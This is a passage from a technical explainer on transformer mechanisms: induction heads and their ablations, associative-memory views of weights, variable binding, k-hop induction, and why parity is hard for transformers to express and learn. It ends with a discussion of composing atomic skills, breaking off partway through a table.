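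One layer isn't enough, because B's vector contains no information about A until an earlier layer adds it. Okpekpe and Orvieto's one-layer transformers did no better than guessing on multi-query recall, and wider vectors didn't help. When they added a simple convolution, which can mix each token with its neighbours, one layer of attention was enough. A one-layer Mamba also learned the task, without clear signs of induction heads, so other architectures can solve the task differently from transformers.

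### Evidence from training and ablation

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in language models of every size. Because the weights of large models are hard to analyse directly, the paper defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. During the repeat, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time and raise that token's probability. Because the tokens are random, the head can't be completing a familiar phrase.

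"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token, so a large difference means that the model predicts much better with more text behind it. The difference was below 0.15 until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it had risen to about 0.4, and it stayed there. At 0.4, the model typically gives the right token 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss curve showed a bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

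The timing alone could be a coincidence, especially since nearly all the models had trained on the same tokens in the same order. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that a head could mix the key at each position with the key before it:

$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\, k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number the network learns for each head, and $\sigma$ turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. This "smeared" key does what the previous-token head would otherwise do. If induction drives in-context learning, one-layer models should now learn in context and deeper ones should start doing so sooner, and both happened.

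The ablations are stronger evidence. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads at test time removed almost all in-context learning. Removing most of the other heads increased the in-context learning score. Olsson and colleagues explain that some tokens can be predicted both from general knowledge of language and from the earlier text, so when ablation damages the model's general knowledge, the earlier text makes a bigger difference. The score is therefore a flawed measure, because it can rise when a model gets worse.

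They had no ablations for their full-scale models. Their own rating of the evidence was as follows:

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

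In a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, one head that passed the random-token test also translated between English, French and German by attending to the word in the earlier sentence whose translation should come next. Another head that passed the test also matched lines built on the same template, putting about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. These heads seem to match tokens that are similar in meaning or role as well as identical ones, but a few examples can't establish how much of the model's performance depends on these heads.

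Okpekpe and Orvieto later trained a one-layer transformer that never learned to recall, yet its loss showed a drop like the one Olsson and colleagues associate with induction heads. This weakens the argument from the training curve, because a sudden drop in loss is not enough to show that a working circuit has formed.

### How much in-context learning depends on these heads

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) has since tested larger models by replacing the output of their induction heads with zeros. The models had to learn patterns in made-up token sequences. Zeroing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A model with 3 billion stayed above chance but lost most of its accuracy. Zeroing can also disrupt a model by giving later layers unfamiliar input, but this is probably not the main reason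 accuracy fell, because zeroing an equal number of other heads had little effect.

That task is close to the one that defines an induction head. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs together encode which task a prompt's examples illustrate, such as "give the opposite". The comparison used 19 natural-language tasks, each prompted with a few worked examples. The two sets of heads hardly overlapped, but heads in one set often had fairly high scores on the other's measure. To separate the effects, the researchers kept the top 2% of induction heads when they removed function-vector heads, and vice versa. They concluded that function-vector heads are the ones that drive in-context learning.

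This conflicts with Olsson and colleagues less than it seems to, because the two studies measured different things. Learning a task from a few examples requires the model to infer the task, while predicting the 500th token better than the 50th often only requires detecting that something has appeared before. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) measured both in the same three models. In all three, removing function-vector heads damaged learning from examples more than removing induction heads did. It also damaged ordinary prediction more near the beginning of a text, after the first few tokens, but this effect then levelled off. The effect of removing induction heads kept growing over the 4,096 tokens and eventually became larger.

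Removing a large share of the induction heads also reduced performance more in the model that had gained layers during training and the model that used the same layers repeatedly than in the standard model. The original claim holds up best for the use of repeated material in long texts, and worst for learning a new task from examples.

### Weights as associative memories

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, describe the matrices in the induction circuit as memories that store pairs of vectors. The building block is the outer product $v u^\top$, a matrix that turns *u* into *v* if *u* has length 1. Adding two outer products stores two pairs:

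$$W = v_1 u_1^\top + v_2 u_2^\top, \qquad W u_1 = v_1 (u_1 \cdot u_1) + v_2 (u_2 \cdot u_1) = v_1$$

The last step requires $u_1$ and $u_2$ to be perpendicular, so that $u_2 \cdot u_1 = 0$. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With the 128 dimensions that Bietti and colleagues used, the typical overlap is about 0.09, so retrieving one item also retrieves only a small amount of each of the others.

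Take the text "A 4 B 3 A". After the first layer, the vector at 4 is $e_4 + r_A$ and the vector at 3 is $e_3 + r_B$. If we combine the second head's query and key matrices into one matrix *M*, it can do the matching with one outer product per token:

$$M = e_A r_A^\top + e_B r_B^\top, \qquad e_A^\top M = r_A^\top$$

The query from the last A is therefore $r_A$. The score at 4 is $r_A \cdot (e_4 + r_A) = 1$, and the score at 3 is $r_A \cdot (e_3 + r_B) = 0$. Softmax turns scores of 1 and 0 into weights of 73% and 27%. If training makes *M* ten times larger, the scores become 10 and 0, and more than 99.99% of the weight goes to 4.

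The pair "A, 4" exists only in the activations for this text, not in *M*. The weights store a link between each token and its own marked copy, and this link is equally useful whatever follows A. The copying matrix has the same form, with one outer product per token linking the token's value vector to its logit.

The rule has one term per token, so it covers only the tokens for which training has supplied a term. Bietti and colleagues demonstrated this with sequences of characters in which most characters followed one another as they do in Shakespeare. In each sequence, a few "trigger" characters were each always followed by the same randomly chosen character. Two-layer transformers predicted the characters after the triggers with over 99% accuracy if the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% if they varied. One-layer transformers reached about 55%. Whether the induction head follows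 a general rule depends on the variety of the training data. It worked for any repeated character when the triggers varied between sequences, but only for the trigger characters when they were always the same.

They then trained a simplified version, with most of the other weights frozen at random values, and checked when each matrix had learned its pairs. The second head's copying matrix learned first, then its matching matrix, then the previous-token head's matrix. This order makes sense because an untrained head spreads its attention evenly. The resulting average includes the right successor, which has already followed the trigger at least once, and this is enough for the copying matrix to learn to link each token to its own logit. Once copying works, attending to the right place improves the prediction, so training can then shape the matching matrices. With the copying matrix frozen,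 they learned nothing. This dependence may partly explain why the circuit forms so abruptly in language models, though those train all their weights together.

This kind of memory can't detect combinations. Given $u_1 + u_2$, the matrix returns $v_1 + v_2$, and it can't return a separate vector for the case where both are present. The network needs a non-linear step, such as an MLP, to do that.

### When recall implements binding and when it doesn't

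Token matching is one way to implement variable binding. In the network that Exoo and colleagues trained on sums with variables, a first-layer head copies each variable's name to the position of the number assigned to it, as a previous-token head would. In the same layer, the "=" at the end of the sum collects the names of the variables to be added. In the second layer, the "=" attends to the numbers that carry those names. The circuit differs from ordinary induction because the query uses names copied from other tokens instead of the current token, and because the retrieved numbers go to an MLP instead of being predicted as the next token.

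The binding IDs of Feng and Steinhardt are another way, since they match an abstract index instead of the name itself. The two methods usually give the same answer, but not in this text:

> Ann Lee 4, Bob Lee 7, Ann Lee

The next item should be 4. An induction head that matches only the current token finds "Lee" twice. If it attends mostly to the most recent occurrence, it copies 7. If it divides its attention between the two, it raises the scores of both numbers. With an index for each person, the network would look up Ann Lee's index and retrieve the number that shares it.

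A head that matched two tokens instead of one would also get this right. But matching any number of tokens would still fail on the swapped boxes that Oh and Demberg used, because after the swap, "Box R contains" still matches the place where the rabbit follows, not the sock.

Induction heads also depend on word order. For the question "Who loves tea?", an induction head would copy whatever follows "tea" in the text, although the answer comes before it. And a network can recall a pair without binding anything, since it can complete "Tim" with "Rice" because the pair occurred earlier, without representing who Tim is. A high score on a recall benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how a model keeps track of entities.

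### Several hops

One lookup is not always enough. If we reduce the assignments in the earlier puzzle to "x 1 y x z 0" and then ask for y, an induction head returns x, which is a name and not a value. A second lookup, with x as the key, returns 1. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, turned this into a general task called *k*-hop induction. For a sequence *X*, they define

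$$\mathrm{find}^1(i) = \max\{\,j \le i : X_{j-1} = X_i\,\}, \qquad \mathrm{find}^k(i) = \mathrm{find}^1\big(\mathrm{find}^{k-1}(i)\big)$$

In words, $\mathrm{find}^1(i)$ is the position just after the most recent earlier occurrence of the token at *i*. The answer after *k* hops is the token at position $\mathrm{find}^k(i)$, or a special symbol if the chain breaks off. Their example is this sequence:

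| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token | b | a | e | b | c | a | b | e | b | d | e | a |

The last token is a. The previous a is at position 6, so the first hop lands on position 7, and the one-hop answer is b. The second hop starts from position 7. The previous b is at position 4, so this hop lands on position 5, and the two-hop answer is c. A third hop would fail because there is no earlier c.

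The second hop ignores the b at position 9 because it searches only to the left of position 7. This is also the right rule for programs. In "x 1 y x x 0", y receives the value x has at that point, so y stays 1 when x later becomes 0. A network that stored "x" as an intermediate answer and then searched for the most recent x would wrongly return 0.

Sanford and colleagues prove that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers, with one head each, are enough for a task with *k* steps, or hops. For one hop this gives the two layers of the induction circuit. The number of layers grows only logarithmically because the network works on all positions at once. For example, if the first hop from position 12 leads to position 7, and the first hop from position 7 leads to position 5, each position holds the result of its own first hop after two layers. In the third layer, position 12 reads the result stored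 at position 7 and has made two hops. If every position does the same, the fourth layer can combine two double hops into four, and the fifth can reach eight.

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Sanford and colleagues therefore trained transformers with two to six layers on sequences of 100 tokens. Each extra layer roughly doubled the number of hops the network could learn. Four layers handled up to 4 hops, five up to 8, and six up to 16. The attention patterns often matched intermediate results such as $\mathrm{find}^2$, which suggests that the networks had learned something like the construction in the proof. Patching those intermediate results would be a stronger test of this.

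The doubling method may explain how the 12-layer network of Wu and colleagues could follow chains of 13 hops, since it needs only five layers for chains of that length. Nobody has shown that their network uses this method.

It is less certain that the depth has to grow at all. Sanford and colleagues prove that it must grow in proportion to $\log k$ when the number of hops, *k*, increases with the length of the text and the network stays fairly narrow, but their proof assumes an unproven conjecture about parallel computing. The conjecture is that many machines with limited memory, each holding part of the description of a graph with *N* points, need about $\log N$ rounds of messages to tell one ring from two rings of half the size. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) points out that the proofs for networks with several layers still either restrict the attention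 patterns or use a more complicated task.

The advantage of transformers over some designs that use less compute doesn't depend on the conjecture. Sanford and colleagues prove that a recurrent network needs either *k* layers or a very large memory to follow *k* hops. The same trade-off applies to several fast approximations of attention, though not to all, and *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) describes one that keeps the logarithmic depth. If a one-layer transformer of moderate size writes out intermediate steps to make up for its lack of depth, it needs at least *k* written tokens for *k* hops. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) uses the difficulty of parity to show that a single layer with *k* heads can't manage *k* + 1 hops without written steps or MLPs between positions.

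## Parity: a simple function that transformers find hard

Each lookup in a chain of hops depends on one earlier pair, whereas parity depends on every bit of the input. For a string of *n* bits, it is

$$\mathrm{PARITY}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = x_1 \oplus x_2 \oplus \cdots \oplus x_n$$

where $a \oplus b$ ("exclusive or") is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The result is 1 for an odd number of ones and 0 for an even number. A person can compute it by going through the string and switching between "even" and "odd" at every 1. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, gives a reason to care about it outside bit strings. To evaluate a statement with several nested negations, a network has to determine whether the number of negations is even or odd.

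Recurrent networks can work in the same way. In the experiments that Hahn and Rofin (2024) set out to explain in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, recurrent networks learn parity easily and still get it right on strings longer than their training examples, while transformers have trouble with both. Three questions about transformers have different answers: whether any setting of the weights computes parity, whether training finds such a setting, and whether the trained network still works on longer strings. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a transformer by hand that computes parity at every length, but when they trained one with the same number of layers and heads, it didn't learn the task.

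### Sensitivity, and the trouble with averages

The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of bits that would change the function's value if flipped. Averaging this number over all $2^n$ inputs of length *n* gives the average sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{as}(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x} s_x(f)$$

The majority function on three bits has sensitivity 0 at 000 and 111, because no single flip changes the majority. At each of the other six inputs, flipping either of the two bits that agree changes it, so the sensitivity is 2. The average over all eight inputs is 12/8 = 1.5. For parity, every flip changes the answer at every input, so the average is 3, the maximum for a function of three bits.

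| Function | Average sensitivity, 3 bits | Growth with the number of bits *n* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First bit | 1 | Stays at 1 |
| Majority | 1.5 | In proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ |
| Parity | 3 | Equal to *n* |

Attention has trouble with high sensitivity because a head computes a weighted average. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 bits, its output is 0.500 for 500 ones and 0.501 for 501. To compute parity, the rest of the network must turn 0.500 into "even", 0.501 into "odd" and 0.502 into "even", and it needs this precision for every input. Majority needs it only when the numbers of ones and zeros are nearly equal. The head could make the difference between outputs larger by concentrating on a few positions, but it would then miss the other bits, any one of which can reverse the answer.

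### Weights that compute parity

Hahn first studied hard attention, a simplified form in which each head reads only the position with the highest score. He proved that no transformer of this kind, with a fixed number of layers and heads, computes parity at all lengths. He sets a small share of the bits to values that attract the heads' attention. Working up layer by layer, he shows that this can leave, for example, 90% of the bits free while the output depends on only a fixed number of them, however long the string is. In a long enough string, some free bit therefore has no effect on the output, although flipping it changes the parity. This method doesn't rule out a transformer that checks whether a string consists only of ones, because a single 0 determines the answer and a head that finds one can ignore the other bits.

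Real transformers use soft attention, which gives every position some weight. Hahn's result for this case is weaker. As Chiang and Cholak restate it, changing one symbol changes the output by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. The network could still be right every time, but the probability it gives to the right answer would approach 50% as the strings get longer.

Chiang and Cholak's hand-built network behaves this way. It has two layers and adds a start token at position 0. Let *m* be the number of ones and *n* the number of tokens, including the start token.

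1. In the first layer, a head attends evenly to all positions and obtains the fraction *m*/*n*.
2. At each position *i*, the MLP compares *i*/*n* with *m*/*n* and leaves a marker only where they are equal.
3. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. The difference between their outputs shows whether the marked position is odd or even.

The MLP can make the marker from three simple functions, each of which replaces negative numbers with zero:

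$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[\max(0,\,m-i-1) - 2\max(0,\,m-i) + \max(0,\,m-i+1)\Big] = \begin{cases} 1/n & \text{if } i = m\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The string 1011 has three ones, so the marker goes to position 3, which is odd. The network converts the count into a position rather than computing its parity directly, and the signal that encodes positions already alternates between +1 and −1.

The implemented network classified every test string correctly at lengths up to 1,000. But when *n* is even, the score that determines its answer has a magnitude of only $2\tanh(c)/n^2$, where *c* is a positive constant that sets how strongly the second-layer heads favour their positions. With *c* = 1 and *n* = 100, the network gives the right answer a probability of about 50.004%. Layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales each vector to a fixed size, can raise this probability to any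 level, but only if the small constant that normally prevents division by zero is set to zero. Every implementation that Chiang and Cholak knew of uses a positive constant, so they doubt that confidence is a useful measure of what a network can express.

Their construction is also impractical because its position signal contains *i*/*n*, which changes with the length, and the final length isn't available in advance when a model produces text one token at a time. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, removed this dependence by using three layers, but every position had to be able to attend to all the others, including later ones. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, constructed a four-layer network that works whether or not positions can attend to later ones. It uses ordinary softmax attention, no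 layer normalisation and a position signal that doesn't depend on the length.

The new network also turns the count into a position, but it has to do so without *i*/*n*. Suppose first that the string contains at least one 1 and that only a small share of its bits are ones. Three layers are then enough:

1. A head gives each 1 a weight of 1 and each 0 a tiny weight of $\alpha/n$, where $\alpha$ is a small constant. Its output is $\gamma = 10/(1+\rho)$, with $\rho = \alpha(1/m - 1/n)$. This number lies between 5 and 10, and its exact value depends on *m*.
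2. The next layer weights each position *i* by $i^\gamma$ and averages $i^{10}$. The result is on the scale of $n^{10}$, so changes in *m* that were tiny in $\gamma$ are now large.
3. The third layer uses this number to give each position a score that is highest at *i* = *m*. The margin over every other position grows at least as fast as $n^6$, so softmax puts almost all the weight on position *m*. The head copies the sign stored there, which is positive for even positions and negative for odd ones.

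The fourth layer, which comes before the other three, handles strings with many ones. It splits the string into an even number of sparse strings, each keeping the bits at regularly spaced positions and having zeros elsewhere. It also sets one extra bit to 1 in each sparse string, so that none is all zeros. Because the number of strings is even, the extra ones don't change the overall parity. The later layers compute the parities of all the sparse strings in parallel, and the last MLP combines them.

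These are existence proofs. Kozachinskiy and colleagues do not train their network, and they give no reason to expect that gradient descent would produce a tenth power.

### Why one layer is not enough

With a single layer and no MLP, one head can't compute the parity of even two bits. The proof is short. The input is $x_1$, $x_2$ and a fixed query token, "?", where the network answers. Let $\Delta$ be the logit for 0 minus the logit for 1. Since attention is a weighted average, $\Delta$ is a fraction:

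$$\Delta(x_1,x_2) = \frac{N(x_1,x_2)}{D(x_1,x_2)}, \qquad N(x_1,x_2) = A + B(x_1) + C(x_2)$$

*A* is the contribution of the query token, which never changes. *B* and *C* are the contributions of the two bits, each multiplied by its unnormalised attention weight. *B* depends only on $x_1$ and *C* only on $x_2$, because before the first layer the vector at each position contains nothing about the other tokens. The denominator *D* is the sum of the unnormalised weights. These are exponentials, so *D* is always positive, and the sign of *N* decides the answer. If the network answers 0 when $\Delta$ is zero or more, parity requires

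$$N(0,0) \ge 0, \qquad N(1,1) \ge 0, \qquad N(0,1) < 0, \qquad N(1,0) < 0$$

Adding the first two numbers and subtracting the other two must therefore give a positive result. But

$$\begin{aligned} N(0,0) - N(0,1) - N(1,0) + N(1,1) = {}& \big[A - A - A + A\big] \\ & + \big[B(0) - B(0) - B(1) + B(1)\big] \\ & + \big[C(0) - C(1) - C(0) + C(1)\big] = 0 \end{aligned}$$

This is a contradiction, so no such head exists. The proof holds for vectors of any length and numbers of any precision.

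In *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye extend the argument to any number of heads. With *k* heads, $\Delta$ is a sum of *k* fractions. Multiplying by all the denominators turns it into a sum of products with *k* factors each, and every factor depends on at most one bit. If there are *k* + 1 bits, each product leaves out at least one. Flipping the missing bit doesn't change the product, but reverses its sign in the alternating sum, so the terms cancel as before. Therefore *k* heads can't compute the parity of *k* + 1 bits.

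They can compute the parity of *k* bits. Rajaraman and colleagues build a network in which head *j* has the denominator *m* + *j*, where *m* is again the number of ones. For two bits, their recipe gives these contributions to $\Delta$:

| Number of ones, *m* | Head 1: $0.5 + \frac{3.75}{m+1}$ | Head 2: $0.5 - \frac{8.75}{m+2}$ | $\Delta$ | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.250 | −3.875 | 0.375 | 0 (even) |
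| 1 | 2.375 | −2.417 | −0.042 | 1 (odd) |
| 2 | 1.750 | −1.688 | 0.063 | 0 (even) |

Each head's contribution either only increases or only decreases as *m* grows, but the two curves bend differently, so their sum can change sign twice. Each additional bit requires one more sign change and one more head.

The theorem covers only a single layer of attention with no MLP. Rajaraman and colleagues show that in that setting almost all functions of *n* bits need a number of heads that grows at least as fast as $2^n/n^2$, while parity needs only *n*.

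Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that no one-layer transformer with an MLP of fixed size computes parity for every input length *n*, however many heads it has. They show that its output depends on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials in the input bits, whose degree doesn't grow with *n*. Daniel Kane had earlier proved that the average sensitivity of such a function grows no faster than $\sqrt{n}$ times a power of $\log n$. Parity's average sensitivity is *n*, so the network must fail on long enough strings. Chiang and Cholak's construction uses two layers, so two is the minimum.

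The restriction to a fixed size is essential. A network with one hidden layer, described by Rumelhart and colleagues in 1986, computes parity for any given length with one hidden unit per bit. Unit *j* switches on if the string has at least *j* ones, and the output adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones. For three ones, this gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. An MLP of this kind could take the fraction of ones from a single attention head. Hsu (2026), in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, measures how far the MLP and the heads can substitute for each other. If the function applied after attention is a ratio of two polynomials of degree at most *p*, then *h* heads can compute the parity of *n* bits only if

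$$hp \ge \frac{n}{4}$$

For 400 bits, the product must be at least 100. Hsu derives a similar bound for ordinary MLPs of fixed depth, provided the scores for the two answers don't come too close together.

These bounds do not prevent a transformer from solving the puzzle about x, y and z, which has only three values to count. An MLP with a few dozen units could handle them. A model that answers short parity questions correctly may therefore have no method that works for long ones.

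### Parity as a chain of lookups

The theorem about heads also limits associative recall, because Rajaraman and colleagues found a way to write a parity problem as a chain of induction hops. Their encoding of the bits 1, 0, 1 is:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token | a | 1 | b | 0 | 0 | a | 1 | b | ? | 1 | ? |

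The chain works through the bits from last to first. Positions 9 and 10 hold the third bit. Positions 5 to 8 are a lookup table for the second bit, in which 0 leads to *a* and 1 leads to *b*. Here *a* means the parity so far is 0, and *b* means it is 1. The second bit is 0, so the table leaves the parity unchanged. If the bit were 1, the table would read "0 b 1 a" and flip the parity. Positions 1 to 4 are the table for the first bit, which is 1, so *a* leads to 1 and *b* leads to 0.

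The first hop goes from the last "?" to the token after the previous "?", which is the 1 at position 10. The previous 1 is at position 7, so the second hop goes to *b* at position 8. The previous *b* is at position 3, so the third hop goes to 0 at position 4. The string 101 has two ones, so 0 is the right answer.

Each position in this encoding still depends on at most one original bit, so the proof about heads still applies, and a single attention layer can't make more hops than it has heads. Adding layers removes this limit. With the doubling method of Sanford and colleagues, six layers are enough for 16 encoded bits.

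The encoding also affects what counts as an atomic skill. Parity reduces to recall, repeated once per bit, if the text supplies the right tables. A plain string such as 101 contains no tables, so good induction heads aren't enough to compute parity. The network would have to learn the rule for updating the parity and store it in its weights.

### Why training rarely finds the solution

Chiang and Cholak trained a network with the same layers, heads and position signals as the hand-built solution, but with larger vectors and MLPs. It still failed to learn parity, and changing the settings didn't help.

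To see why, they started from the hand-built solution and varied only the weight that produces the fraction of ones. At its correct value of 1, accuracy was perfect. On either side, the error rose and fell so rapidly that gradient descent would have trouble reaching the correct value. As a rough calculation, suppose the weight is 1% too large and the string has 100 ones. The network then marks position 101 instead of position 100 and gives the wrong answer. At 2%, it marks position 102 and is right again, but it is now wrong for a string with 50 ones.

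Hahn and Rofin prove that this fragility is not peculiar to one construction. They measure the average squared change in the output *T* when all the weights $\theta$ (except those for positions) move a small distance $\rho$ in a random direction $\delta$:

$$L_{\rho,n}(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\|\delta\|=\rho}\big(T_{\theta+\delta}(x) - T_\theta(x)\big)^2$$

For a network whose outputs are +1 and −1, they show that as the strings get longer, even the smallest such movement eventually causes a change of at least about as(*f*)/*n*, minus a term that is very small if the vectors are long. For parity, this ratio is 1, the same change as replacing every answer with 0, the midpoint between "even" and "odd". For majority, the ratio goes to zero. In their training runs, solutions became more fragile as the strings got longer for parity but not for majority.

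The theorem describes the region around a solution rather than the path training takes, so it doesn't prove that gradient descent can never reach one. It does explain why theories that considered only expressive power made the wrong prediction. Parity has a simple program in RASP, a small programming language designed to mirror what transformers can do, yet transformers rarely learn it.

A related problem, computing the parity of some of the input bits when the network must learn which ones matter, is hard for a different reason. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, build on the known result that no gradient-based method with finite precision can solve this in a reasonable time when there are exponentially many possible sets of bits. Two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs. A guess that includes all the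 right bits and one wrong one therefore does no better than chance, and the gradient contains almost no information about how close the guess was. Hahn and Rofin note that transformers learn such functions well when the number of relevant bits is small and fixed. The average sensitivity then stays low too, since the other bits have no effect.

### Longer strings

Even when a transformer fits parity on short strings, it usually fails on longer ones. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) cites four studies that documented the difficulty with parity, including one by Anil and colleagues from 2022. For a time, a 2023 proposal by Zhou and colleagues seemed a possible explanation. They conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks with a short program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, and suggested that parity might have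 no RASP-L program. Hahn and Rofin point out that researchers don't understand the power of RASP-L well, so the proposal can't settle why transformers find parity hard.

The constructions from 2025 and 2026 show that one fixed set of weights can compute parity at every length, so a general lack of expressive power can't explain why transformers find it hard. Hahn and Rofin's explanation is that a sensitive function requires either large weights or strong amplification by layer normalisation. For parity with fixed weights, the average squared amplification must grow roughly as $\sqrt{n}$. Training on short strings rewards only as much amplification as those strings need.

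Part of the difficulty with longer strings also affects tasks simpler than parity. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers to report the first bit of a string, a task with an average sensitivity of 1. Networks trained on strings of 10 bits did hardly better than chance on strings of 1,000, because the other positions diluted the attention on the first. Multiplying the attention scores by $\log n$ fixed this completely. It also improved machine translation when the training sentences were short and the test sentences long. This scaling helps a head focus on one position as the text grows, but a network computing parity must use every position.

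### Writing out the intermediate parities

A transformer that may write down intermediate results doesn't need to compute parity in one forward pass. It can reduce the problem to a series of two-bit parities in at least two ways. For the string 1011, they are:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running tally | 1 ⊕ 0 = 1 | 1 ⊕ 1 = 0 | 0 ⊕ 1 = 1 | 1 (odd) |
| Tree of pairs | 1 ⊕ 0 = 1 (first pair) | 1 ⊕ 1 = 0 (second pair) | 1 ⊕ 0 = 1 (both results) | 1 (odd) |

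In the running tally, each step combines the latest result with the next bit. In the tree, which Kim and Suzuki use, the first two steps don't depend on each other, and the third combines their results. Eight bits take seven operations with either method, but the tree arranges them in three levels.

Writing the steps down helps for two reasons. The first is that it keeps sensitivity low. Each written token depends on only two earlier tokens, so its sensitivity is 2 however long the string is. This fits Hahn and Rofin's finding that the fragility disappears when the network has a scratchpad. The network still has to find the right two tokens, but attention is good at this kind of lookup.

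The steps also make it easier to find out which bits matter. One of Kim and Suzuki's examples is the parity of 8 bits hidden among 16. There are 12,870 sets of 8, and a nearly correct set predicts the final answer no better than chance. But there are only 120 pairs of input bits, and if the training data include the intermediate results, the network can learn each pair separately, then the pairs of pairs, and so on up the tree.

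*How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent trains a one-layer transformer to solve parity if the network sees the correct earlier steps during training. The paper also gives a method that needs no training on parity. It repeatedly applies a network that has learned to tell whether the first and last tokens of a string are the same, adding each answer to the string. This works because testing whether two bits are equal amounts to computing their parity.

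*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* proves that, with hard attention, the number of written steps needed to compute parity must grow at least in proportion to the number of bits. While any bit remains unread, the parity could still be even or odd.

### Parity inside language models

Most of what researchers know about parity comes from theorems and from small networks trained on the task. Researchers have found circuits for binding and recall in pretrained language models, but there seems to be no published circuit for the parity of a bit string. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) comes closest. It reports that some language models, when following a series of swaps, compute whether the resulting arrangement is an even or an odd permutation, which is a different kind of parity.

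A bottom-up explanation of how a language model solves the puzzle about x, y and z would therefore be weakest at the last step, from 1, 1 and 0 to "even", for which researchers have only candidate explanations. The model might count the ones, compare the values two at a time, or have memorised the answers for short lists. These methods would fail in different ways on a longer puzzle.

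## Why mastering the parts does not guarantee the whole

If researchers found the missing circuit for parity and could fully explain binding and recall, they would know how a network performs each skill in the puzzle about x, y and z, but not whether it can solve the puzzle. A network might give the right value for y and correctly identify 1, 1 and 0 as containing an even number of ones, yet fail a question that requires both skills.

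### What counts as atomic

The three skills are not clearly separate, although this way of stating the problem assumes that the task has definite parts. Computing the parity of four bits takes three exclusive-or operations, so a study could treat exclusive or as the single skill and parity as a composition. A circuit much like the induction circuit can perform binding, as it does in the network that Exoo and colleagues trained on sums. Rajaraman and colleagues turned parity into a chain of lookups, which makes it a recall task when the text supplies the lookup tables.

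Induction can also depend on binding. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, the heads that perform induction over abstract variables rely on heads in earlier layers to replace tokens with variables and on heads in later layers to retrieve the token bound to the predicted variable. In "dog cat dog, sun sea", for example, the pattern is A B A, so the next variable is A, which is bound to "sun" in the second group.

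Whether a skill counts as atomic therefore depends on how the task is divided, and researchers divide tasks at very different levels. *Laying the Foundation First?* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2024) treats arithmetic as an atomic skill, although it teaches models to multiply 12 by 43.5 in several smaller steps. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) treats a single historical fact as the unit, such as the year the telephone was invented.

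Whether an error counts as a failure to combine skills depends on which skills a study treats as atomic. A network that can compute exclusive or but not parity has failed to combine skills if the study treats exclusive or as atomic, but has failed at a single skill if the study treats parity as atomic.

### The argument and its three strengths

Once a study has fixed its units, the argument has three premises:

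1. The network performs each skill reliably when a task requires only that skill.
2. The whole task requires something more. The network must choose the right skill at each step, apply the skills in the right order, and leave each result in a place and form that the next skill can read.
3. Practice on one skill at a time need not train these abilities.

It follows that a network can master every skill and still fail at the whole task.

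In the puzzle, a network trained only on questions like "what is y?" learns to bring the value of y to the last token and raise the logit of "1". A network trained only on the parity of bit strings learns to read bits from input tokens. Neither task rewards a network for putting the value of y where the parity mechanism reads its bits, or for representing that value in the same form as an input token.

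The third premise is the easiest one to doubt in the case of language models, because they don't learn skills in isolation. Their training text is full of problems that combine skills. The argument shows only that success on the parts is no guarantee, so we need evidence to establish that a particular network fails to combine them. That evidence can support three claims of very different strength:

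| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No network of this size can do the whole task | A mathematical proof | One set of weights that works |
| Suitable weights exist, but training does not find them | A working set of weights, together with training runs that fail | Ordinary training runs that succeed |
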